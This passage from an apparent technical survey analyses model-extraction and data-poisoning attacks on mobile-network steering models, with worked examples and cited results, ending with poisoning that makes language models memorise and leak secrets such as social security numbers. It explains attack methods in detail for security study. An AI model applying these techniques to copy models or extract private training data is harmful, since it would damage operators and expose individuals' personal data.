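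Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a variant that searches for uncertain points using only the local copy, so the search uses no queries. They tested it on support-vector machines with curved boundaries. On the census data, queries fell from 10,901 to 48 and accuracy rose slightly, from 96.98% to 98.2%. On a breast cancer dataset, queries fell from 1,101 to 119, but so did accuracy, from 99.3% to 96.4%, so part of that saving came from accepting a less accurate copy.

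The advantage is not guaranteed. The same researchers point out that for some targets an active learner needs about as many examples as a passive one, and that it is very difficult to analyse what one query reveals about a deep neural network. Probing a mobile network also takes time and risks discovery, whereas an adversary querying Amazon's online prediction service paid a hundredth of a cent per prediction. The most informative probes lie near the boundary, where small changes cause handovers, so an efficient extraction could move a real device back and forth between cells many times.

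### Training a substitute

Training a substitute model requires the least knowledge of the target. The adversary collects inputs, records the target's outputs, trains a model of its choice on these pairs and tests it on held-out pairs. The substitute need not have the same form as the target. In the two-input example, a neural network trained on a few hundred forecasts would closely reproduce the plane without containing the numbers 1.5 and −30, but only where the adversary had data. If all the data lay on the line $l = s/20$, the network would fit them perfectly and could be wrong everywhere else.

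Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) ran the most systematic recent test of what makes a substitute succeed, in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They attacked three image classifiers that returned only hard labels, trying 180 combinations of substitute, data, budget and query strategy on each. Fidelity depended heavily on the data. With 10,000 queries against one target, a substitute reached 91.01% fidelity when the queries came from the target's own training distribution, 84.69% with similar images from another collection, and 73.40% with synthetic images.

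The adversary using synthetic images would not have noticed the difference, because the same substitute agreed with the target on 92.38% of the images held out from the adversary's own collection. Tests on ordinary weekday traffic could also overstate how closely a copy of a steering model matches the original.

The substitutes also copied correct answers much better than mistakes. Those with the same architecture as their targets reproduced between 95% and 98% of the targets' correct predictions, but only 21% to 51% of the incorrect ones. Accurate targets were therefore easier to copy faithfully. The researchers describe the target's accuracy as a limit on fidelity, although a larger substitute for their least accurate target slightly exceeded it, with a fidelity of 91.95% against an accuracy of 91.76%. Poor copying of mistakes makes a substitute less useful to an adversary who plans to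 exploit a steering model's errors. At most 16% of the tiny image changes that caused errors in a substitute also caused errors in the target, although the researchers suspect that larger changes would have done better.

High agreement can also arise without much extraction. If two independently trained models each pick the right cell in 90% of cases, both are right in at least 80%, so they agree at least that often even though neither copied the other. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that much of the success reported in the literature reflects data the attackers already had. This objection applies strongly to a malicious xApp, which can read measured data rates in the SDL and could train a throughput predictor on them without observing the operator's model. An experiment would have to compare the substitute with such a predictor to show that the xApp's probes contributed anything.

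*GraphIP-Bench* (2026) tests attacks on graph neural networks, the type of model that Gonzalez Bermudez and colleagues propose for handovers. In one family of attacks, fidelity rose quickly up to about half of the reference query budget, after which more queries added little. Another attack, which picks its queries by how central a node is in the graph, was the most query-efficient on several datasets but became unstable on one where each node had about 37 neighbours. A busy cell may have links to hundreds of devices, so a method that does well on sparse graphs could do badly on a mobile network.

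*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) found that two of four attacks on language models produced much less faithful copies with 10,000 queries than with 100. In Oliynyk and colleagues' tests with synthetic images, choosing queries by active learning raised fidelity by 3 to 5 percentage points at 10,000 queries but sometimes lowered it at 5,000. They suggest that the early copies were too poor to identify useful queries. An adversary who can make only a few hundred changes to network data might do just as well with random or evenly spaced probes as with carefully chosen ones, unless the model is simple enough for bisection.

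A shared starting point can make a model easier to copy. In *Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025), the attacker and the owner could both build on public image models. With 5,000 queries, the attacker's copy agreed with a target built on a large public model 94.28% of the time, compared with 73.20% for a target built on a smaller, older one. The first target was also much more accurate (97.61% against 80.74%), which may explain part of the gap. An attacker would not have this advantage against a steering model that a supplier trains from scratch on its own measurements.

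Randomness in the target's answers protects it from copying in some cases but not others. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) compared ordinary image classifiers with ones whose outputs vary from one query to the next. With random outputs, the copy agreed with its target less on handwritten digits, about as much on pictures of clothing, and slightly more on a third dataset.

None of these percentages applies directly to traffic steering. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) collects 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 concern image classifiers, and only a small fraction of those are comparable with one another. It judges work in other fields too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate such attacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs, similarly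 does not rank extraction methods across papers, because studies tend to change several factors at once. It recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries, which would show an operator how much an adversary gains from each additional day of probing.

### Copying a learned policy

A steering model trained by reinforcement learning complicates extraction because each decision affects the situations that follow. Suppose the policy has learned to avoid ping-pong and in effect requires a forecast of 24 for most devices but 30 for a device that has just changed cell. At a load of 0.5, the boundary is 12.67 dB for most devices and 16.67 dB for a device that has just switched. An adversary who probes at 14 dB and ignores the device's history gets contradictory answers. The copy therefore needs recent events as input as well as current measurements.

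Researchers have mostly treated this as imitation learning, in which a learner observes an expert's actions and is trained to copy them. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, showed that the technique can extract policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes its own attack as the first of its kind. The adversary in that attack can run the target in its normal environment and observe states and actions, but cannot manipulate the states or see scores for the actions the policy did not choose.

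The attack by Chen and colleagues has two stages. The adversary first trains a classifier to identify the target's training algorithm from sequences of actions, since different algorithms produce policies that behave differently even on the same task. The adversary then uses that algorithm to train a copy alongside a second network. The second network is trained to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the target's, while the copy is trained to make the two indistinguishable. Chen and colleagues consider the attack successful if the copy's total reward and choice of actions are both close to the target's. They report reaching 100% of the target's performance and a behavioural fidelity of up to 97%.

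Fidelity on single decisions can overstate how well a copy reproduces a policy. If a copy matches 97% of decisions and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of matching 20 decisions in a row. After a mismatch, the device is in a different cell from the one the target would have chosen, and the adversary's records may contain few such situations. Copying the behaviour also does not determine the objective behind it. In the work of Wadud and colleagues, doubling the weights on throughput, handovers and ping-pong together would not change which policy is best, so an adversary cannot infer the weights' absolute size even from a perfect copy.

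Chen and colleagues' adversary does not manipulate states, so it resembles the passive observer for whom load always equalled $s/20$. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) makes the same distinction between active imitation, in which the learner can query the expert about further cases, and passive imitation, in which it can use only what it has seen. Perturbing a steering model's inputs would make the imitation active, but the adversary would then need to know which situations are worth creating. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method called Stealthy Imitation addresses this problem by comparing the copy with the target and shifting its queries step by step towards the states that occur in the target's normal use. The survey nonetheless describes extraction attacks on deep reinforcement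 learning as limited so far.

The closest parallel to a malicious cell comes from road traffic. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) studies an attack on a fixed controller that sets the lights at a junction. The attacker sees and falsifies the queue reports from only one of the approaching roads. A copy of the controller trained on this partial view predicted its choices with an accuracy of about 0.79, against 0.99 for a copy that saw every road. The less accurate copy was still good enough for choosing false reports that increased delays. A cell that sees only its own reports and the devices it gains or loses would face a similar restriction, and it might also be able to choose effective false reports using a copy that is wrong about one time in five.

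## What do perturbed training data reveal about how a model learns?

A copy of a fixed model may go out of date the first time the operator retrains. An adversary whose records reach the training set can try to learn how the model changes when its data change, which stays useful for longer. Under the before-and-after reading of Poisoning for Extraction, the adversary would add a record, wait for the operator to retrain, and compare the model's new outputs with its old ones. A regression with a single input is simple enough to show exactly what this comparison reveals.

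### One added record

Suppose that a predictor forecasts a data rate $y$, in megabits per second, as $wx$, where $x$ is a measure of signal quality. The operator fits $w$ by ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 + \lambda w^2 .$$

The second term is a penalty that discourages large coefficients, so that the model doesn't chase noise in the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives

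$$w = \frac{B}{A}, \qquad B = \sum_i x_i y_i, \qquad A = \sum_i x_i^2 + \lambda .$$

The adversary knows neither $A$ nor $B$, but one forecast gives it their ratio, because dividing the forecast by $x$ yields $w$. Call this first value $w_0$. When the operator retrains with an added record $(x, y)$, $B$ grows by $xy$ and $A$ by $x^2$, so the new coefficient is

$$w_1 = \frac{B + xy}{A + x^2} .$$

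Replacing $B$ with $w_0A$ and solving for $A$ gives

$$A = \frac{x\,(y - w_1 x)}{w_1 - w_0} .$$

The adversary chose $x$ and $y$ and can read $w_0$ and $w_1$ off the forecasts, so it can calculate $A$.

If $A = 100$ and $B = 200$, then $w_0 = 2$ and the forecast at $x = 5$ is 10. The adversary adds a record that lists a rate of 35 at that signal quality. After retraining, the coefficient is $375/125 = 3$, and the formula returns $5\,(35 - 15)/1 = 100$.

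Querying the fixed model could not have revealed this number, because a predictor with $A = 10{,}000$ and $B = 20{,}000$ also has a coefficient of 2 and makes the same forecast for every input. The same false record would move that predictor's coefficient only to about 2.012, because a larger $A$ makes the coefficient less sensitive to new records.

Once the adversary knows $A$, it can predict the effect of any further record. After the first retraining, $A$ is 125 and $B$ is 375, so a record of $(5, 0)$ would lower the coefficient to $375/150 = 2.5$, and a record of $(5, 45)$ would raise it to 4. If the adversary can see new genuine records, it could also update its copy by adding them to its own totals. But the injection was unnecessary if it only wants to copy the current predictor, since one forecast was already enough to determine the coefficient.

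### What the response leaves open

In the example, the sum of squares contributes 90 to $A$ and the penalty contributes 10. No number of injections can separate the two, because every response depends only on their sum. A predictor with a data term of 60 and a penalty of 40 would react identically to any sequence of added records. The adversary can conclude only that the penalty lies between 0 and 100.

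This changes if the operator averages the squared errors instead of adding them up. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), a study of poisoning in linear regression, uses this averaged loss. Averaging over $n$ records is equivalent to keeping the sum and multiplying the penalty by $n$, so each added record increases the penalty slightly. If the penalty contributes 10 in total across 20 records, each record accounts for 0.5.

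Adding an empty record, with $x = 0$ and $y = 0$, would then reveal which form of the loss the operator uses. Under the summed loss, the record changes nothing. Under the averaged loss, it raises $A$ to 100.5 and lowers the coefficient to about 1.990, which gives the ratio of the penalty per record to $A$. The record $(5, 35)$, added alone to the original data, now moves the coefficient to 2.988, and the two results together give $A = 100$ and a penalty of 0.5 per record. Any two records that move the coefficient to different values would also work. The adversary still needs to know the number of records to calculate the total penalty of 10.

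An adversary who can read the training records can find the penalty much more easily, without injecting data or retraining the model. It can compute $\sum x_iy_i = 200$ and $\sum x_i^2 = 90$ from the records and get the coefficient, 2, from one forecast. Then $A = 200/2 = 100$, and the penalty is $100 - 90 = 10$.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else in the training data has changed, which is unlikely if the operator retrains every night on that day's measurements. Suppose that other new records shift the coefficient by up to 0.2 in either direction. If the adversary observes 2.8 instead of 3, it calculates

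$$A = \frac{5\,(35 - 14)}{0.8} \approx 131,$$

and if it observes 3.2, it calculates $5\,(35-16)/1.2 \approx 79$. A disturbance of 0.2 in the coefficient thus leaves a range of more than 50 in the estimate of $A$. The effect of the empty record, a change of 0.01, would vanish in that noise. The adversary could repeat the experiment over many retrainings, or it could make the false record more extreme. With $(5, 135)$ the undisturbed coefficient would be 7, and the same shift of 0.2 would leave a range of only 95 to 105.

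Extreme records are also the easiest to filter out. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues propose a training method that repeatedly fits the regression and leaves out the points with the largest errors. If this method discards the false record, $w_1$ equals $w_0$ and the formula divides by zero. The adversary could not tell whether the operator had discarded the record or had so much data that one record made no difference.

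### Several inputs

With $d$ inputs, $w$ and $x$ become vectors and $A$ becomes a symmetric matrix. The same steps give

$$A\,(w_1 - w_0) = x\,(y - w_1^{\top}x) .$$

Each retraining supplies $d$ equations of this kind. A predictor with 20 inputs has a matrix with 210 distinct entries. To recover them, an adversary needs 20 injections in different directions, each followed by a retraining and enough queries to determine all 20 coefficients. If the operator retrains nightly, this takes almost three weeks. Injecting all 20 records at once wouldn't save time, because the adversary would see only their combined effect.

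The matrix's off-diagonal entries show which inputs rise and fall together in the training data. The matrix also shows which combinations of inputs the data has few records of. If signal and load nearly always rise together, the operator has few records with a strong signal and a low load, and a handful of false ones could change the forecasts for such cells considerably. This information is useful to someone who plans to poison the model later, but much less useful to a rival who wants to run the model elsewhere.

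### Influence functions

For models without a formula like $B/A$, an influence function gives an approximate answer. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that minimise the total training loss, and let $\ell(z, \theta)$ be the loss on an added record $z$. At the minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero. The added record contributes a gradient of its own, and the parameters move until the two balance again. To a first approximation,

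$$\theta_1 - \theta_0 \approx -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta_0) .$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta_0)$ gives the direction and strength of the new record's pull on the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, penalty included, at $\theta_0$. It describes how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum, so its inverse determines how far they give way. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. An adversary observes outputs rather than parameters, and the corresponding change in the forecast for an input $x$ is

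$$f_{\theta_1}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x) \approx -\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta_0) .$$

The additional factor, $\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$, measures how sensitive that particular forecast is to each parameter.

In the ridge example, $H = 2A = 200$ and the record $(5, 35)$ has a gradient of $-2\cdot 5\,(35 - 10) = -250$. The formula predicts that the coefficient will rise by 1.25, but it rises by 1. The prediction is too high because the formula omits the curvature that the new record adds to the loss. For a milder record of $(1, 7)$, the prediction is 0.05 and the true change is 0.0495. So the formula works best for small changes, which are also the hardest for an adversary to detect.

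Koh and Liang popularized influence functions in machine learning in 2017. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, cite that work as one of two that use the conditions at a minimum to calculate exactly how parameters respond to poisoned points. Neural networks often don't meet those conditions. The derivation sets the gradient to zero, but training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum.

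A network's parameters may also be able to change in some directions without affecting its outputs, as when ReLU units are rescaled. Unless training penalises large weights, the loss is flat in these directions and $H$ has no inverse. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ makes it invertible, but the result then depends on the constant.

Retraining can also change a model's outputs when the data are identical, because a neural network's loss can have many minima and a different random start may lead to a different one. An influence function describes small shifts around one minimum and cannot predict a move to another. The adversary would therefore need to observe, as a control, a retraining before which it changed nothing, to see how much the outputs vary without its interference.

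The size of the Hessian, $H$, is less of a problem for steering models than for large image or language models. The 2,225-parameter network that Tramèr and colleagues copied has a Hessian with about 2.5 million distinct entries. *LSTM Neural Network Algorithm for Handover Improvement in a Non-Ideal Network* (Prananto, Iskandar and colleagues, 2024) includes a handover network with 18 inputs, four hidden units and one output. That network has 81 parameters if every unit has a constant, so its supplier could easily calculate the full matrix. An outsider could not, because it doesn't have the training data and parameters that $H$ depends on. It would have to train a substitute on similar data and calculate the influence on that model, or measure the influence by injecting records.

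A few injected records may not visibly change a neural network. According to Lu and colleagues, attacks that require knowledge of only the training data, such as flipping the labels of some examples, are weak and often fail against deep networks. Their own stronger attack assumes that the adversary knows the training data, the model and the training procedure, and it generates tens of thousands of poisoned points together. But they judge an attack by how far it lowers overall accuracy, which is a coarse measure because individual outputs can change while accuracy stays the same.

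### Inferring the data from the change

Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*, showed how much information such shifts can contain. Unlike a poisoner, their adversary neither adds the new data nor knows what they are, and tries to infer them from the model's outputs before and after an update.

The adversary picks 100 inputs and submits them to the target model before and after the owner updates it. The model is a classifier that returns a probability for each class, so with ten classes, subtracting one set of probabilities from the other gives 1,000 numbers. A neural network then turns these numbers into a guess about the data used in the update.

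To train that network, the adversary needs examples for which it knows the answer. It trains its own model with the target's architecture, on data from the same distribution, and makes 10,000 updated versions using updates it has chosen. Salem and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 updated versions of the target. They report that the attack also works under weaker assumptions about architecture and data.

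When the update consisted of a single example, the attack identified that example's class with an accuracy of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 0.68 on handwritten digits, against about 0.10 for guessing on both. The third dataset is closer to mobile networks. It records how many Instagram users checked in at places in New York in each hour of the week, and the model predicts what kind of place each one is. The attack's accuracy on this dataset was 0.97, against 0.29 for guessing. The attack also tried a harder task, reconstructing the example itself. By mean squared error, it did 22% better on the digits than picking a random example of the correct class, 107.1% better on the photographs and 114.7% better on the check-ins.

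The attack worked less well on larger updates. When the update contained 100 photographs, the attack identified the most common class among them with an accuracy of 0.29, almost three times as good as guessing but far from reliable. The researchers tested updates of at most 100 examples, which they call a simplified setting. They also trained the models for one pass on the new data alone, which gives each new example a lot of weight. Any one record would have much less effect on a throughput predictor that an operator retrains from scratch on months of measurements.

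The ridge example shows why the number of outputs matters. An observer who knows that $A = 100$ and sees the coefficient rise from 2 to 3 can conclude only that the new record satisfies

$$x\,(y - 3x) = 100 .$$

The records $(5, 35)$ and $(10, 40)$ produce the same update, as do infinitely many others. If the model has one coefficient, its forecasts reveal only that coefficient, however many the observer collects. A neural network has many parameters, and its answers to 100 inputs can shift in many ways, so the observer can use them to distinguish between updates that would look identical in a simple regression.

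These experiments show that even one training example can leave a recognisable trace in a network's outputs, so an adversary attempting extraction has something to observe after injecting a record. However, all four of Salem and colleagues' attacks recover information about the data, and none tries to recover the training method or predict the model's next change. To recover the training method, an adversary could update its own models with a known record under different learning rates or penalties, then train a network to tell these settings apart. The adversary would need to guess the target's architecture well enough for the same differences to appear in the target.

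### A predictor that refits for every request

The inject, wait and compare method assumes that the model stays the same for a period between retrainings. The throughput predictor in the Open RAN reference software may not have such a period. *Analysis of AI/ML algorithms for the management of open 5G mobile networks*, a master's thesis by Boukhayar Bouazza (2022), goes through the published code step by step. For each cell available to a device, the predictor reads the last 11 measurements, which cover about 100 milliseconds. It then fits a vector autoregression to the cell's stored history, saves the model under the cell's name and applies it to the 11 measurements to get a forecast.

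The history has two columns, the amounts of data that the cell carried downlink and uplink. The model uses the previous ten values of both to forecast the next value of each, so it has 40 weights, plus two constants if each equation has one. Eleven measurements cannot determine that many weights because they contain only one complete example of ten values followed by an eleventh. The training history has to be longer than the input and includes it, so a recent false measurement affects both the training and the input, as in the testbed.

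The O-RAN Software Community's documentation confirms only part of this account. Its overview of the predictor describes the request, the forecasts and the database, but doesn't name a prediction method. Its *Release Notes* (2021) date the first prototype of machine-learning prediction to version 0.0.4 of July 2021; before that, the xApp sent mock forecasts. One of its test logs lists separate tests for training and prediction, and a log for version 0.0.5 shows the installation of statsmodels, a statistics library that provides vector autoregression.

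These records show that the xApp contains its own training code, but not that it trains at every request. The evidence that it does comes from Boukhayar Bouazza's account of the code and from the testbed of Aizikovich and colleagues. Prananto and colleagues, who modified the same software, list as an advantage of a neural network that the model can be saved and reused without going back to the training data for each prediction.

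If the predictor does refit each time, an adversary can separate the two effects of a false measurement by waiting. After 11 further measurements, or about a tenth of a second, the false value has left the input, but it is still in the training history. Take the simplified model in which each value is $a$ times the one before, and suppose that a cell's measurements are 100, 100, 120 and 100, where the 120 is false. The most recent value is genuine again, so any remaining effect must come from training. Least squares gives

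$$a = \frac{100\cdot 100 + 100\cdot 120 + 120\cdot 100}{100^2 + 100^2 + 120^2} = \frac{34{,}000}{34{,}400} \approx 0.988,$$

and the forecast is 98.8 instead of 100.

This remainder depends on the length of the history. With 100 pairs of consecutive measurements instead of three, the forecast would be 99.96. In this idealised case, the adversary could calculate how much history the predictor uses, much as it calculated $A$ in the ridge example. It could also wait for the remainder to disappear, which would happen when the false value dropped out of the training data. On a real cell, traffic changes from moment to moment, so a remainder of 0.04 in 100 would be impossible to see. The predictor also runs only for flagged devices, so there may be no forecast to observe at the right moment.

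The predictor's test for drift in its data could also mislead the adversary. Vector autoregression assumes that the average and variability of a series don't drift over time, so the predictor tests the data and transforms them if they fail. If a small false measurement made the data fail, the predictor would fit a different kind of model, and the forecast might jump. An adversary who attributed the jump to the coefficients would get them wrong.

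The published code also limits who can carry out such an attack, because its two data columns describe only the cell, not the device. Boukhayar Bouazza criticises this, since a device's throughput depends on its position and signal. Prananto and colleagues found that the unmodified software, with its original training data, would choose the same target cell in all their simulations, however the device moved. Falsifying a device's signal measurements would therefore not change these forecasts. A malicious cell could change them by misreporting its own traffic, and an xApp could do so by overwriting the cell's records. A user device would have to send or receive enough real data to alter the cell's total.

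Prananto and colleagues instead propose a saved neural network, which again stays fixed between retrainings. Their simulations suggest that such a model may depend more on individual training records. They simulated a device downloading files while moving past a building that blocked the signal, and trained each method on 25, 50 or 100 runs. When a simple neural network chose the cell, 58.8% of downloads succeeded after training on 25 runs and 91.9% after training on 100. The figures were 92.7% and 95.3% with their version of vector autoregression, and 91.8% and 97.6% with a network designed for time series. A model whose performance depends so heavily on another 75 runs is probably also easier to change with a few false ones, although changing the amount of data is not the same as adding a false record.

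### Learning from rewards

Aizikovich and colleagues note that many steering designs use reinforcement learning. Here a false record can reveal settings that have no counterpart in regression. In Q-learning, one common method, the model keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, training changes the estimate by

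$$\eta\,\big[r + \rho \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s,a)\big] .$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each correction, and the discount factor $\rho$ sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. Let $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, and suppose that the adversary raises one recorded reward by 10. The estimate for that situation and action ends up 1 higher than it would have been. If that action was already the best one in that situation, the next time training processes a step leading there, the estimate for the earlier step rises by an extra $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.09$. An adversary who could see both changes could calculate $\eta$ and $\rho$.

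In practice, the attacker would probably see only which cell the model picks. Raising an estimate by 1 changes that choice only if the estimates for the two best cells were less than 1 apart, so most injections would produce no visible response. Repetition can also hide the learning rate. If training goes over the same record hundreds of times and the data contain no other record of that action in that situation, the estimate moves towards the full increase of 10, whatever the value of $\eta$.

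Wadud and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation, which limits the size of each policy update, so a false reward ten times as large does not necessarily have ten times the effect. An adversary who assumed that it did would underestimate how strongly the model responds to smaller changes. Wadud and colleagues also train offline, so a false record would have no effect until the operator collected new data and trained the model again.

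The largest difference from regression is that a steering policy affects its own training data. In the ridge example, the genuine records stayed the same whatever the adversary added. But if a false reward makes a learned policy prefer another cell, the resulting handovers change the genuine measurements in the next training set. The change in the policy after a second retraining then reflects both the false record and the genuine records it altered. To separate the two effects, the adversary would need to know how the network would have developed without the injection. An operator who reused the original logs would have a better chance of finding this out than an outsider.

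## Can poisoned training data make a model leak more?

Poisoning for Extraction can also mean that the adversary chooses false records to make the retrained model leak more information. Several research groups have shown that this works when the adversary wants the training data. There has been much less research on whether it also helps an adversary copy the model.

### Making one record stand out

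The ridge regression with $A = 100$ and $B = 200$ shows why such poisoning works. Its coefficient is 2, so its forecast at $x = 5$ is 10. Suppose the adversary wants to know whether the training data also include a certain device's record, $(5, 10)$. That record lies on the fitted line, so including it leaves the coefficient at $250/125 = 2$. The forecast is 10 either way, so the adversary cannot tell from any number of queries whether the record was included.

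Now the adversary adds one false record, $(5, 35)$. Without the device's record, the coefficient rises to 3, as before, and the forecast to 15. With it, the coefficient is $425/150 \approx 2.83$ and the forecast about 14.2. The device's record has become an outlier, so its presence changes the output. Four copies of the false record would widen the gap between the two forecasts from 0.8 to 1.4, but ten would narrow it to 1.2, because the false records then start to outweigh the genuine one.

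Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) applied this principle to membership inference in *Truth Serum*. They point out that adding correct copies of the target record would be a mistake, because the model would then learn the record whether or not the original was there. Their clearest example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the $k$ training records most similar to an input. With $k = 3$, the adversary adds one correctly labelled copy of the target, one mislabelled copy, and one mislabelled record very close to it. If the target is in the training data, the three nearest records are the target and its two copies, so the correct label wins by two votes to one. If it isn't, the nearby record casts the third vote and the wrong label wins. As long as no other training record is equally close, a single predicted label, without confidence scores, shows with certainty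 whether the target was in the training data.

Results are less clear-cut for neural networks, so the researchers measured how often the attack succeeded. They trained 128 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10. For each of 250 target photographs, they added between 1 and 16 copies to the training data, all with the same wrong label. They then treated each classifier in turn as the target model and the others as shadow models, which an adversary trains to learn what outputs to expect when a given record is or isn't in the training data.

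When set to wrongly flag 0.1% of photographs absent from the training set, the attack recognised 7% of those present. Adding eight false copies of each target photograph raised this to 59%. The paper's headline figure of under 0.1% poisoned data is based on a single target, for which eight copies amount to about 0.03% of a training set of 25,000. The experiment attacked all 250 targets at once, with up to 4,000 false records in total, and the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. A repeat with only 50 targets gave similar results.

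For example, without poisoning, the classifiers gave the correct label for one photograph of a ship a confidence of at least 99.98%, whether or not they had trained on it. With 16 false copies, the confidence ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% for classifiers that had trained on the photograph and from 0% to 2.4% for those that hadn't. Any value above 2.4% therefore showed that a classifier had trained on it.

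The attack made the most difference for records that had been hardest to detect. Among the safest 5% of photographs, four mislabeled copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. The copies also had to share the same wrong label. Four copies with four different wrong labels worked worse than no poisoning at the low error rates that matter for singling out individuals.

These results give some support to Dayaratne and colleagues' "Poisoning for Inference". A malicious xApp could in principle use suitable false records to find out whether the operator still trains on a particular older record. It would need to know that record, or a similar one, in advance, and it would need numerical outputs. A handover does not provide these, although later work has adapted the method to models that return only labels.

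An adversary who controls much more of the data can expose records without choosing targets. In a separate experiment, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues combined 12,500 genuine photographs with 12,500 from an adversary, all with the same label. At the 0.1% error rate, detection across all the genuine photographs rose from 9% to 16%. When the attack was set to find half of them, the share of false alarms fell from 24% to 3%. This resembles two operators pooling their data to train a shared steering model, but a malicious xApp would be unlikely to supply half of an operator's training set.

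The researchers also inferred a missing detail of records they otherwise knew. On census data, adding 16 false copies per person raised the detection rate for women from 1% to 30%, again with 0.1% false alarms. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than simply predicting gender from the person's other recorded details. An xApp's inference about a subscriber would likewise need to be better than a prediction from the measurements the xApp can already read.

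### Revealing a proportion

Poisoning can also reveal what share of the training data has some property. Suppose an operator trains a steering classifier on 1,000 records, 100 of which come from an adversary. The adversary wants to know whether train passengers account for 30% or 70% of the 900 genuine records. For simplicity, assume that all train passengers' records have the same input features, that 40% of the genuine ones are labeled "move", and that the model predicts whichever label is more common among them. Without poisoning, the model predicts "stay" for a train passenger whether the share is 30% or 70%.

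The adversary labels all of its 100 records as train passengers who should move. If the genuine data contain 270 train records, 108 of them are labeled "move", and adding the false records makes it 208 out of 370, or 56%. If the genuine data contain 630 train records, 352 out of 730 are labeled "move" after the false records are added, or 48%. The model predicts "move" in the first case and "stay" in the second, so the adversary can tell from one hard label which proportion is correct. With 300 false records and 700 genuine ones, the shares would be 75% and 63%. The model would predict "move" in both cases, and the adversary would learn nothing from the label.

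Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021), in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, introduced this attack. In general, let $p$ be the poisoned share of the training set, $t$ the share of genuine records with the property, and $q$ the original probability of the label that the adversary promotes. After poisoning, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p + t(1-p)\,q}{p + t(1-p)} .$$

Without poison ($p = 0$), the formula reduces to $q$ and no longer depends on $t$. The attack works best on inputs whose label is already uncertain, because a small shift then changes the decision. The researchers prove that it succeeds when there are enough such inputs and the training method comes close to the best possible classifier. By their account, a well-trained model is therefore more exposed than a poor one.

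They tested the attack on models that predict income from census records and on spam filters trained on company emails. The adversary knew the training method and could draw similar records of its own, but it saw only the labels the model returned. It had to distinguish, for example, a training set that was 40% female from one that was 60% female. With poison making up about 10% of the data, the adversary's accuracy exceeded 90% in every experiment. The attack even worked for a random feature the researchers had added to the records, which had no connection with income or spam. An earlier attack with full access to the model's parameters but no poison hardly beat guessing on that feature.

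*SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that needs much less poisoned data. The attack uses the model's confidence scores, which still differ between the two candidate proportions when the predicted labels don't. The adversary trains at most four shadow models for each proportion, learns the usual range of scores for each, and checks which range better fits the target model's scores. In a direct comparison with 3% poisoning, SNAP inferred the share of women in a census dataset with 91% accuracy, compared with 57% for the method of Chase and colleagues, and ran 56.5 times faster.

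Small groups need the least poison, because a few false records outweigh the group's real ones. Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned 0.4% of a dataset and could then tell with 96% accuracy whether women in sales made up 1% or 3.5% of it. Eight false records were enough to tell with at least 95% accuracy whether a rare group was present at all. The attack can also estimate a proportion without a list of candidate values. In one experiment, where the true share of women in sales was 3.9%, the estimate was 24.9% without poison and 4.3% with 1% poisoning.

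Such an attack on a steering model might show that an operator has few training records from trains or indoor cells. An adversary could use this to work out where the model's forecasts are likely to be weak, but would still have to query the model to learn the forecasts themselves.

### Forcing a model to memorise a secret

In all of these attacks, the adversary starts with a known record or a specific question about the data. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, set out to recover a secret that the adversary has never seen, such as a social security number in a language model's training text. The adversary knows the format of the record and the words that precede the number. It creates decoys with the same words but random numbers, and arranges for training to make the model worse at predicting them. In the most direct version, training minimises

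$$\sum_{\text{genuine}} \ell - \alpha \sum_{\text{decoys}} \ell ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a record and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the attack. Genuine training lowers the loss on the true number while the decoys raise it on the alternatives, so the model ends up memorising the true number as an isolated exception.

The researchers tested three threat models. In the first, the adversary can change the loss function, as in the formula. In the second, it can only contribute data, so it adds a short string of text to each decoy. It chooses the string using a surrogate model of the same architecture, so that ordinary training on the decoy has roughly the effect of the minus sign. The third is federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and a server averages the results. One of the ten participants is malicious, and another holds the secret.

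The experiments targeted 100 secrets at once in nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers counted the secrets that a model produced with a probability above 0.5, so two attempts would probably be enough to obtain each one. Without poisoning, at most 1% of secrets met this threshold in ordinary training. An attacker who controlled the loss function raised the share to 99% or 100%. An attacker who controlled only the data reached 54% to 76% on the six smaller models and 98% to 100% on the three larger Llama models. A malicious participant in federated learning reached 83% to 100%. On three models that process both images and text, the data-only attack recovered 83% to 90% of secrets.

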